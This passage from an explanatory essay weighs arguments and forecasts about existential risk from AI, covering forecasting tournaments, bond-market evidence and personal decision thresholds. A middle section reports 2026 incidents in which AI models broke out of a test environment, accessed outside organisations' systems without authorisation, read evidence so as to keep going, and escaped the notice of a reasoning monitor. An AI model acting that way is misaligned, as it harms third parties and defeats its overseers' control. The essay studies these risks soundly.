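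An AI somewhat cleverer than any person wouldn't necessarily be a match for society, because power depends on more than individual intelligence. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the ocean. Most of that difference comes from knowledge and cooperation built up over generations. The Manhattan Project needed about a hundred thousand people for several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann working on it. Grace concedes that AI systems can read what humanity has written and may well coordinate better than people do, so society's advantage would delay the danger more than remove it.

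For her most general objection, she rewrites the whole argument with "corporation" in place of "AI system". Corporations pursue goals, nobody can give them exactly the right ones, and they can do far more than any individual. The rewritten argument seems to imply that they would have destroyed humanity, but they haven't. Someone might answer that corporations consist of people, who can refuse to go along. But then the danger from AI depends on that difference, and the argument has to include it.

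Most of these gaps are quantities that nobody has measured, such as how persistently AI will pursue its goals or how much easier a takeover would be for AI than for a person. They are good reasons to be less confident in the argument, but they don't show that the true values are safe. Grace likewise thought that enough of the uncertainties might turn out badly to make existential risk a reasonable concern, but she could not see how anyone would come to think an existential catastrophe overwhelmingly likely.

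### Allowing for flaws that nobody has found

Grace could list only the gaps she had thought of. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, offer a way to allow for the rest. When an expert calculates the chance of a disaster, the result is really the chance of disaster if the calculation is sound. To get the overall chance, one also has to consider what happens if it isn't:

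P(X) = P(X | sound) × P(sound) + P(X | unsound) × P(unsound)

Here X is the disaster, and P(X | sound) is its probability if the argument is sound. In their example, a report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is one chance in a thousand that the report contains a serious flaw, and one chance in a thousand of disaster if it does. The overall chance is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

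Serious flaws are probably more common than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every paper were scrutinised as closely as those in leading journals, and only the worst errors lead to retraction. In a check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11 per cent of the statistical results contained mistakes.

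Suppose the engineer gives the AI argument a 50 per cent chance of being sound. If it is sound, she puts the chance of catastrophe at 30 per cent. If it isn't, she uses 1 per cent, based on the record of similar predictions. Her overall estimate is 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 1, or about 16 per cent.

| Her credence that the argument is sound | Resulting chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 90% | 27% |
| 50% | 16% |
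| 25% | 8% |
| 10% | 4% |

Doubt about the argument can greatly reduce the estimated risk without making it negligible. Even if she gives the argument only a one in ten chance of being sound, her estimate is about 4 per cent.

She can choose the credence by assessing the background theory, the model built on it, and the calculation separately, as Ord and colleagues suggest. Carlsmith's multiplication is easy to check. The doubtful parts are the theory (whether it makes sense to describe trained systems as having goals) and the model (whether six premises capture what matters). If she gives each of these a 70 per cent chance of being adequate, the argument has a 49 per cent chance of being sound.

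The right background figure depends on why the argument fails, because an unsound argument can still have a true conclusion. A figure of 1 per cent may be reasonable if the argument fails because AI has no goals of its own, but it is too low if the argument fails only because it describes the wrong route to disaster.

She also has to avoid discounting twice. Carlsmith had already tried to allow for his doubts about specific visions of the future when he chose his probabilities, so anyone who halves his 5 per cent may be counting the same doubts again. A blogger's revisions show how much the final figure can depend on such discounts. In *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, Robins (2026) worked through a list of claims about AI and got a P(doom) of 42 per cent, up from 37.5 per cent the year before. His all-things-considered figure rose fivefold over the same period, from 3.38 to 17.42 per cent,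 mostly because he changed how he adjusted the first result. In 2025 he had divided it by more than ten to allow for various general doubts. In 2026 he dropped most of those and instead took a weighted average with the superforecasters' much lower estimate, giving theirs 60 per cent of the weight, a figure he admits is largely arbitrary.

The same discount applies to arguments that AI is safe. Suppose a critic shows the engineer a detailed case for putting the risk at 0.1 per cent, and she thinks it 80 per cent likely to be sound. If it is unsound, she falls back on her estimate of 16 per cent. Her overall estimate is then 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 16, or about 3.3 per cent, more than thirty times the critic's figure. If she thought an argument that catastrophe is 99 per cent certain was equally likely to be sound, her estimate would be about 82 per cent. Ord and colleagues note that doubt about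 an argument raises very low estimates and lowers very high ones.

### Who has to prove what?

Some critics would reject every figure in these calculations. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that a trustworthy probability can come from a record of similar events, as in insurance, or from a well-tested theory, as with asteroid impacts. Nobody has either for human extinction by AI. That leaves personal judgement, which varies between people by factors of ten or more. A good record on ordinary questions can't show that a forecaster is skilled at judging very rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a democratic government owes its citizens reasons they could accept, and shouldn't restrict their freedom because of somebody's hunch.

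Narayanan and Kapoor make a good case against any policy that would be right if the risk were 10 per cent but wrong if it were 2 per cent. But refusing to state a probability isn't the same as stating a low one, and they don't claim that the risk is zero. They favour measures that make sense across a wide range of estimates.

The philosopher David Thorstad puts the burden of proof on the people who are worried. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), he argues that runaway growth in machine intelligence is an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence. He also gives reasons to expect slower progress, such as that good ideas become harder to find and that one slow part of a process can hold up the rest. Carlsmith's argument doesn't depend on runaway growth, so these reasons have limited force against it. But Thorstad has also demanded such evidence for the claims in Carlsmith's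 report, especially for the step from "power would be useful to an AI" to "AI will seize it".

How much evidence the engineer needs depends on what she wants to conclude. If she starts out thinking there is a 1 per cent chance that the danger is real, she needs evidence that is 99 times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't to reach 50 per cent. To reach 5 per cent, she needs evidence that is only about five times as likely. A claim can therefore fall well short of Thorstad's standard and still be worth investigating.

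Alexander had warned against trusting clever arguments, but he also warned against taking comfort in ignorance. The economist Tyler Cowen had argued that nobody can foresee the effects of AI and that people should press ahead. In *MR Tries the Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023), Alexander replied that "so it will be fine" doesn't follow from "we have no idea what will happen". If astronomers saw a huge alien ship approaching the Earth, nobody could confidently predict what the aliens would do, and people would have little reason to feel reassured by that uncertainty.

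His example works because an alien ship is already frightening. People also can't foresee all the effects of a new programming language, and they are right not to worry about it. Ignorance alone doesn't justify alarm or calm, so someone has to show that advanced AI is more like the ship, which requires at least part of the detailed argument.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a paper on how to judge public risks, argues that the worse the possible outcome, the less evidence a warning needs before people have to take it seriously. It uses the case of the space shuttle *Challenger*. On the night before the launch in January 1986, Roger Boisjoly and other engineers warned that cold weather could stop the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets from working. They had no large statistical trials to rely on and couldn't prove that the seals would fail, and managers approved the launch. The shuttle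 broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board. When a decision can't wait, and doing nothing is also a decision, people have to work with rough and disputed judgements.

The comparison is imperfect, because Boisjoly was asking for only a short delay and understood the mechanism he was worried about far better than anyone understands the aims of a future AI. But it does show that the burden of proof can't be the same for every response. Banning a technology requires a stronger case than delaying it, and funding research into its dangers requires a weaker one. In *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, the philosopher Richard Chappell (2026) accordingly replaces the long chain of reasoning with a deliberately minimal argument that uncertainty about something so important justifies caution and research. He says that when other philosophers dismiss AI risk, he often can't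 tell whether they think it is negligible or think people should ignore it even though it isn't. His argument has fewer steps that could be wrong than Carlsmith's, but it doesn't provide an estimate of the risk or establish how much caution is enough.

### Which predictions has anyone checked?

Part of the engineer's trouble is that she judges the argument by how it reads. A better test is whether its predictions come true. In 2023, *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* found strong experimental evidence that AI systems exploit mistakes in the goals people give them. It found no public example of a system seeking power against its makers' wishes, so people had to rely on theory for that step.

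More evidence came in July 2026. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three outside organisations during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error had given them internet access. Anthropic at first treated the episodes as something close to an operational accident, in which the models attacked real targets because they thought these were part of the exercise.

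In September Anthropic withdrew much of that explanation in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which also covers a fourth case. Its researchers had rerun parts of the episodes, varying the evidence the models saw. In the worst case, stronger hints that the target was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but it stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic concluded that the models tended to interpret evidence in ways that let them continue, and that they were willing to risk harm to finish a task. Its testing before release had not revealed how serious the problem was. One of its monitoring systems, which checks a model's written reasoning, would also have missed the worst case, because it judged from that reasoning that nothing real was at stake.

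A configuration error can't explain everything that happened that summer. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported a separate case in which a Claude model took a series of unauthorised actions after testers had deliberately given it internet access.

These incidents confirm that capable AI can do serious things that nobody wanted while pursuing a task somebody set. They also show that developers' tests can miss this, and that the reasons a model gives for its behaviour are not a reliable guide to the causes. All of this supports Carlsmith's premise that well-behaved systems are much harder to build than ones that merely look worth deploying. They don't show AI wanting power for its own ends. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, no coordination between models and no aim beyond the assigned exercise, and one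 model broke off its attack when it realised that the target was real. (The evaluation organisation METR is investigating the incidents independently, which matters because Anthropic has so far been judging its own products.)

The engineer can roughly estimate the strength of this evidence. She might think such incidents 90 per cent likely by now if Carlsmith's premise is true and 50 per cent likely if it is false, since complicated software misbehaves in either case. His 40 per cent probability for that premise then rises to about 55 per cent. With the first two premises set to 100 per cent, the chance of catastrophe rises from about 10 to about 13 per cent. The increase is modest because the incidents provide little evidence about whether such failures would grow until people lost control altogether.

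Grace's essay allows another check, because it describes what the world would look like if each gap mattered. She expected that if AI never became very goal-directed, demand would be mostly for systems that turn an input into an output without trying to achieve anything in the world. Companies have instead rushed to build agents, and in the incidents some of those agents found routes to their targets that nobody had planned. Yet, much like her imaginary Walmart manager, they kept to the exercise they had been given and didn't pursue a larger goal. On the evidence so far, her doubts about whether AI will be persistent and resourceful look weaker than in 2022, but those about whether it will want to take over are still largely untested.

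The same events gave Robins reasons for both more and less concern. AI systems had done things that they themselves admitted were wrong, so he lowered his probability that intelligence brings moral goodness from 30 to 15 per cent. But he raised his probability that people would spot and stop a dangerous system from 20 to 30 per cent, because the incidents had alarmed companies and officials before any catastrophe occurred. He also said that the past year had disproved the fear of a sudden jump from harmless to deadly AI. That claim is too strong, since early warnings don't rule out a later jump.

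Carlsmith had counted warnings like this among the main reasons a trillion-dollar disaster might never happen. The next question is therefore whether developers fix the underlying problem or only the failures they notice. In a reconstruction of the worst case, newer Claude models took severely harmful actions about 30 per cent of the time, compared with about 80 per cent for the model involved. Anthropic believes current training methods can probably fix these particular faults, but it calls reliably aligning much more powerful systems an unsolved technical problem.

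## Who has forecast AI better so far?

The engineer can't check most steps of the argument, because they concern events that haven't happened. But people on both sides have made predictions about AI with dates attached, and some of those dates have passed. If one side had a clearly better record, she could give more weight to its opinion on the steps she can't check.

Much of the evidence comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which the psychologist Philip Tetlock helps run. His earlier tournaments identified the first "superforecasters", generalists with a record of accurate short-range forecasts. Until 2022, nobody had asked a large group of superforecasters about human extinction.

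### Four months of argument

The institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants forecast the risks from AI, nuclear weapons and disease, along with dozens of nearer-term events. Of the participants, 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts on one of the risks or on catastrophic risk in general.

Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described the four stages to Rodriguez and Harris (2024) in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Everyone first made forecasts alone. Superforecasters and experts then worked in separate teams. In the third stage the organisers merged these teams, and in the last each team read what the others had predicted. People could revise their forecasts at every stage, and they wrote more than five million words explaining them.

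The organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so for questions beyond 2030 they also asked participants to predict one another's forecasts, and rewarded those who came closest. They also paid for explanations that other people found useful. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these medians from 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts.

| By 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
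|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI causes extinction or leaves fewer than 5,000 people | 0.38% | 3% |

The 1 and 6 per cent figures from this tournament are the two groups' estimates of extinction from any cause, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* shows. People often quote them as the figures for AI, and Karger did so himself in the interview.

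The organisers hoped that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would lead the two groups to agree, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*. But Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months. The researchers suspect that people look for evidence that confirms their opinion when no result that could embarrass them is due soon. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was. This counts against the worried side, though sceptics face no such result before 2100 either.

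Some participants blamed the format, in which they typed comments to a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. One recalled waiting more than a week for a reply and forgetting the subject by then. About half the experts dropped out, compared with 19 per cent of the superforecasters. The experts were also far from a random sample of their professions, since 42 per cent had been to an effective altruism meetup, so Trammell's filter had probably affected who was in the group before the tournament began.

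The figures are also less precise than they look. When the institute asked members of the public similar questions, people who answered in odds ("1 in so many") gave estimates about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An employee of the institute thought the effect was probably smaller among the tournament's participants, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are more used to probabilities. It is unclear how much smaller, but if answering in odds lowered the superforecasters' estimate only tenfold, it would fall from 0.38 per cent to about 0.04 per cent.

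When the organisers asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the various risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. Superforecasters put nuclear war first only when they imagined dividing $50 billion in a world that had so far spent nothing on these risks, and only in the survey after the tournament.

### What had happened by 2025

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute scored the 38 questions, out of 172, whose answers were known by then. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability each group assigned to what AI went on to do.

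| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| The score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

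Progress surprised both groups, but it surprised the superforecasters more. The experts gave the Olympiad result 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did, and for the other three results the ratio was between 2.2 and 3.5. The same improvement in language models lies behind all four results, so it is safer for the engineer to treat them as little more than one test. Multiplying the ratios, as she could if the tests were separate, would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. If she started out trusting the two groups equally on AI progress, a single ratio of 2 to 4 would raise her confidence in the experts from 50 per cent to between 67 and 80 per cent.

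Over all 38 questions, however, the groups were about equally accurate, because the experts did worse than the superforecasters on other topics, such as green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air, and the experts overestimated it by more. Experts in both fields expected faster change than superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. This suggests that some of the AI experts' success came from a general habit among experts of expecting a lot from the technology they study. The climate results don't show that the AI experts were merely lucky, though, because the climate experts were different people.

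The institute also tested two very simple methods, which were to assume that nothing would change and to extend the existing trend. Individual forecasters didn't beat either one. The median of everyone's forecasts did much better than a typical individual and perhaps slightly better than assuming no change, but it didn't beat extending the trend. These crude outside views scored well partly because many of the questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. Assuming no change fails when something does change, so it would have been useless for predicting the Olympiad result.

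The institute found that the correlations between forecasters' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-run risk were all close to zero. The most accurate people in the tournament were about as worried about extinction as the least accurate. The tournament's next big batch of questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 per cent chance, and experts gave it 9 per cent.

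Not all good forecasters think the danger is low. Samotsvety, a small forecasting group with a strong record, gave a 25 per cent chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, provided no other catastrophe came first. This figure isn't directly comparable with the tournament's 0.38 per cent, because a takeover need not kill everyone. Even so, it is evidence against the idea that forecasting skill by itself leads people to dismiss the risk.

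### Looking for a question that would settle it

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with fewer people and a single subject, AI. It recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. For eight weeks they read, wrote and talked on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31. The institute published the results in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

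The worried participants' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25 per cent at the start to 20 per cent at the end, while the sceptics' median rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent. Little of even this small change came from the discussion. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public were paying more attention to AI after the release of GPT-4. By the end, each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the disagreement.

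The participants' main task was to find "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their forecasts for 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down without human help. Both sides would become more worried if that happened. But a typical pair from opposite sides disagreed by 22.7 percentage points about 2100, and they expected the answer to narrow that gap by only about 1.2 points, or 5 per cent.

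Karger recalled that the sceptics thought such a finding had about a 1 per cent chance of happening, and that it would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1 to 1 per cent. Since they were about 99 per cent sure that it wouldn't happen, they would expect their estimate to barely change. Even if it did happen, a sceptic at 1 per cent would still be 19 points below someone at 20 per cent.

Most of the cruxes run until 2030, and few have been settled so far. In the incidents of summer 2026, models broke out of a test environment and entered other organisations' computers. This is only partial evidence on the METR question, which also covers whether a model can keep itself running against its makers' wishes. Still, a sceptic who gave the full finding a 1 per cent chance in 2023 should probably give it more now. Another crux for the worried group was a declared war between major powers lasting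 at least a year, which they thought would speed up investment in AI. No such war had begun by December 2026.

The two sides mostly wanted different evidence. Sceptics cared about new lethal technologies and AI visibly seeking power, while the worried group cared about progress in alignment research. Their underlying habits of thought also differed. Sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The worried group started from what happened to large mammals when a more intelligent species arrived.

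The two groups' views were closer than their headline figures. One sceptic wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Both groups thought it about 90 per cent likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant mental tasks. When the institute asked about the next thousand years, and included disasters such as the loss of half the population or a severe fall in wellbeing, the sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance and the worried group 40. Much of the dispute was about dates. The median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the world by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450.

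The project defined catastrophe narrowly, as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years in which the population stayed below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion. This excludes a permanent AI takeover that leaves people alive and the economy growing, which is one of the outcomes the engineer's book warned about. Her own figure should therefore be somewhat higher than the one she takes from this study.

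### The forecasts of 2026

Since 2025 the institute has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of AI scientists, people in the industry, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. In the first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) wrote that nearly all forecasts fell far short of the AI companies' warnings about imminent superintelligence.

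One of those forecasts can already be checked. In August and September 2025, the 277 experts in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) made forecasts about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematical problems that each carried a million-dollar prize. The median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040, which is equivalent to a constant chance of about 6 per cent a year. A proof of one of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, appeared in November 2026. Few of the experts probably expected that within 15 months.

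Software shows the same pattern. METR measures the length of tasks that AI can complete with an 80 per cent success rate, based on how long a skilled person would need. When LEAP's eighth survey opened on 20 April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. Experts expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a new Anthropic model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

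That survey also repeated a question from nine months earlier about how important AI would be by 2040. On its scale, 7 is a technology of the decade, like credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, like electricity. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap between them halved. On some questions superforecasters now expect faster progress than experts do. Their median date for AI that completes eight-hour software tasks with 80 per cent success is 2028, compared with the experts' 2030. The view that superforecasters as a group expect little from AI is based on their forecasts from 2022 and is out of date.

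People who expected very fast progress have made mistakes too. *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and several colleagues, describes AI taking over AI research within a few years. It predicted that by the middle of 2025 AI would score 85 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, up from 72. The best actual score was 74.5, as the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* acknowledges, so the improvement was about a fifth of what was predicted. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey from the start of 2025, many of whose questions were based on the same view of the future as the scenario. The combined forecast was about right on benchmarks, too low on AI companies' revenue and too high on how much the public would care about AI, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

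In 2026 the errors were again on the side of caution. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), one forecaster gives an early score to predictions from mid-January. By early March, the prediction about the length of software tasks AI could complete already looked too cautious. The forecaster later thought AI had also disproved a prediction that it wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal, but after checking found this harder to judge.

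The panel's reported results need careful reading. *A major flaw* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that one question asked what percentage of panellists would choose each of three descriptions of AI progress at the end of 2030. The institute had presented the answers as probabilities, so a forecast that 23 per cent of panellists would choose "rapid" was reported as a 23 per cent chance of rapid progress. The two figures can differ a lot. Someone who is certain that progress will be moderate might still expect a fifth of the panel to call it rapid. The institute corrected its report and its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*.

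A larger body of evidence also suggests caution about collective forecasts. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions on four forecasting platforms. Events generally happened about as often as the forecasts implied, but the forecasts were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

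The engineer could now ask an AI system instead of human forecasters. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI systems equal or beat the best people on ordinary forecasting questions, but that nobody yet knows how well this skill carries over to unusual ones, including conditional questions such as "if this happens, how likely is that?". The chance of catastrophe if AI becomes very capable is a conditional question, so for now an AI system's answer has the same weakness as a superforecaster's.

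### Would the bond market know?

Unlike survey answers, market prices depend on what people do with their money. According to the efficient market hypothesis (EMH), those prices reflect what is known. In *AGI and the EMH* (2023), the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish used real interest rates, which are interest rates after inflation, to argue that investors were not expecting transformative AI, safe or dangerous, within about thirty years.

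If people expect AI to make them much richer soon, they have less reason to save now. If they expect it to kill them, they also have less reason to save. In both cases borrowers have to offer higher interest to persuade anyone to lend. A standard formula is

real interest rate = impatience + yearly chance of extinction + θ × growth rate

where θ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. With impatience at 1 per cent, θ at 1 and growth at 2 per cent, the rate is 3 per cent. If everyone expected growth of 30 per cent a year, it would be 31 per cent. If they expected a 10 per cent chance of extinction every year and ordinary growth, it would be 13. No rich country's government was paying anything like that in 2023, when long-term US bonds yielded about 1.5 per cent after inflation.

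This is good evidence that investors weren't confident of either outcome, but much weaker evidence that they thought both unlikely. Suppose an investor thinks there is a probability p that a bond's payment in thirty years will be worthless, because everyone is either dead or so rich that the money hardly matters. The bond is then worth (1 − p) times what it would otherwise be, and its yearly yield rises by −ln(1 − p) ÷ 30.

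| Chance that the payment will be worthless | Addition to the yearly yield (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.2 |
| 20% | 0.7 |
| 50% | 2.3 |
| 90% | 7.7 |

If every investor shared the engineer's original estimate of 20 per cent, yields would be only 0.7 percentage points higher, and ordinary news about inflation or government borrowing can move them that much. The yield on those US bonds rose by about one percentage point between early 2023 and the end of 2025. Growing expectations of AI may have contributed, but so may large government deficits and the end of a long period of low interest rates. At the start of 2026, bond prices were therefore still evidence against the near-certainty of an early boom or catastrophe, but they were too imprecise to separate a 20 per cent chance from a 2 per cent chance.

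Critics also doubt that people who foresee a catastrophe can move prices, because few can borrow large sums for thirty years and spend the money before the catastrophe comes. Chow and his co-authors answered that an investor can instead bet on bond prices falling, and collect as soon as other investors become worried, long before any disaster. That is true, but the investor may lose money for years while waiting. Markets can also be slow to react to an unfamiliar danger. US share prices reached a record high on 19 February 2020, nearly four weeks after China locked down Wuhan, and then fell by about a third in five weeks.

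The direction of the effect is also uncertain. Someone who expects AI to take their job might save more, which would push interest rates down. That could cancel out the upward pressure on rates from people who expect AI to bring growth. Halperin, an economist, has since helped Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) ask about the economy directly in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*.

### Progress and danger are separate forecasts

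People who dismissed AI risk because they thought capable AI was far away were wrong about timing and ability, often by a wide margin, and they should trust their next forecast of AI progress less. But people who foresaw the progress aren't necessarily right about catastrophe. Someone can correctly predict that a country will build nuclear power stations quickly without knowing whether the reactors will melt down.

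Forecasters' conditional estimates show how much expecting AGI affects their view of extinction risk. After the 2022 tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that AGI would exist by 2070. The superforecasters who answered raised their median estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 from 0.225 to 1 per cent, and the AI experts raised theirs from 2 to 6 per cent. Even with that assumption, the superforecasters' median was half the experts' original median, so most of the disagreement in that survey was about what capable AI would do.

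The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports newer estimates, made by experts in May and June 2026, of the chance that AI will kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100. The median was 2 per cent if AI remained only a capable assistant in 2030, and 10 per cent if by then it matched or surpassed the best people at both mental and physical work. Suppose the engineer adopts both figures and, for simplicity, ignores the cases in between. If she thinks rapid progress is 20 per cent likely, her estimate is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2, or 3.6 per cent. If the events of the past two years persuade her that it is 60 per cent likely, her estimate rises to 6.8 per cent. That increase is justified, but the 10 per cent is still an untested judgement, and correct forecasts about mathematics or software will not test it, however many there are.

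(The same panel's next survey asked about benefits. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* includes a ten-year rise in life expectancy among the possible results of rapid progress, so experts who expect more danger from faster AI expect more good from it as well.)

Smaller disasters would test the forecasts better. The median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage, and the median superforecaster gave 70 per cent. Both groups thought that if such an event happened, there was a one in four chance it would come by 2031, which implies an overall chance of roughly 16 to 18 per cent by that date. In their written reasons, forecasters disagreed about whether an early disaster would frighten governments into acting before anything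 much worse happened.

They also gave a 50 per cent chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. The suspension didn't count, because Anthropic had already released the models.

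## What should one person do about it?

The engineer might reasonably put the probability that the danger is real anywhere from about 3 to 12 per cent, depending on the method she uses and the people she trusts. She can act without narrowing that range, because some decisions need much less confidence than others.

### Four decisions, four thresholds

Suppose an action costs C whether or not the danger is real, and does good worth B only if it is. At a credence of p, the action is worthwhile if p × B is more than C, which means that

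p > C ÷ B

If an action would do 20 times as much good as a person gives up to take it, but only if the danger is real, it is worth taking only if she puts the chance of real danger above 1 in 20 (5 per cent). The engineer might judge her options as follows. The figures are illustrative, and other people's would differ.

| Decision | What it costs her | Times it repays the cost if the danger is real | Credence needed |
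|---|---|---|---|
| Reading further | A few weekends | 200 | 0.5% |
| Supporting public action | Some evenings, and the harm a bad law might do | 50 | 2% |
| Giving money | The good the money would do elsewhere | 20 | 5% |
| Changing career | Pay, seniority and the good she does as an engineer | 5 | 20% |

At 9 per cent she would do the first three and keep her job. At 3 per cent she would read about AI safety and write to her representative, but give her money to something else.

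Reading has the lowest threshold because it takes little time and can change the other three decisions. Suppose she expects to give $20,000 to health charities over the next ten years, and thinks there is a one in ten chance that reading will show her a use for the money that does twice as much good. Reading is then worth as much as an extra $2,000 donated to those charities (0.1 × $20,000). It has no value for these decisions if it couldn't change what she does.

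Supporting a law takes little of her time, but a bad law would mostly harm other people, so the credence she needs before supporting one depends on what it does. Outside audits of AI companies would help catch security flaws even if no AI system ever tried to escape control, so she could support them at a very low credence. A ban on advanced AI would deny people the medicines and wealth the technology might have brought, so she should be much more confident before supporting one.

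The threshold for changing career varies most from person to person. The engineer would have to start again as a beginner. A programmer who could move to a safety team in the same company, at the same pay, gives up far less and might need a credence of only 2 per cent.

### What dismissal does to the value of one more worker

If other people dismiss the danger, it is less likely to be real, but one more person can do more good if it is, because fewer people are working on it. The eleventh person to work on a problem can often take up an important task that nobody has tried, whereas by the time ten thousand people are working on it, somebody has probably tried most of the obvious ones.

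A common assumption is that the value of one more worker is inversely proportional to the number already there. This would be true if every doubling of the field achieved the same amount. The expected value of joining is then proportional to

credence ÷ number of workers

Suppose dismissal makes the field ten times smaller, so that each extra worker does ten times as much good if the danger is real. In the earlier calculation of how far the world's disbelief should move the engineer, her credence fell from 20 per cent to either 12 or 3. Compared with a world without the dismissal, the expected value of her joining is six times as high at 12 per cent (10 × 12 ÷ 20), but only 1.5 times as high at 3 per cent. At 2 per cent, her lower credence would cancel out the benefit of joining a smaller field.

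Dismissal can therefore be a reason to work on a problem even though it is also evidence that the problem isn't real. This doesn't justify working on every neglected idea. Hardly anyone works on perpetual motion, but physicists' reasons for rejecting it lower the probability that it's possible by far more than a factor of ten.

The sixfold gain depends heavily on the assumption about field size. If the value of an extra worker falls only with the square root of the number of workers, most of the gain disappears.

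| How the value of one more worker depends on the size of the field | Credence falls to 12% | Credence falls to 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Inversely proportional to size | 6 times | 1.5 times |
| Inversely proportional to the square root of size | 1.9 times | 0.5 times |
| Does not depend on size | 0.6 times | 0.15 times |

Dismissal may also make the work less effective. A safety researcher who finds a dangerous fault achieves little if companies ignore the finding and legislators won't meet anyone who mentions it. If this makes each worker a third as effective, the sixfold gain shrinks to a doubling, and the 1.5-fold gain becomes a loss of half. In very small fields, the first few workers also lack colleagues to check their results.

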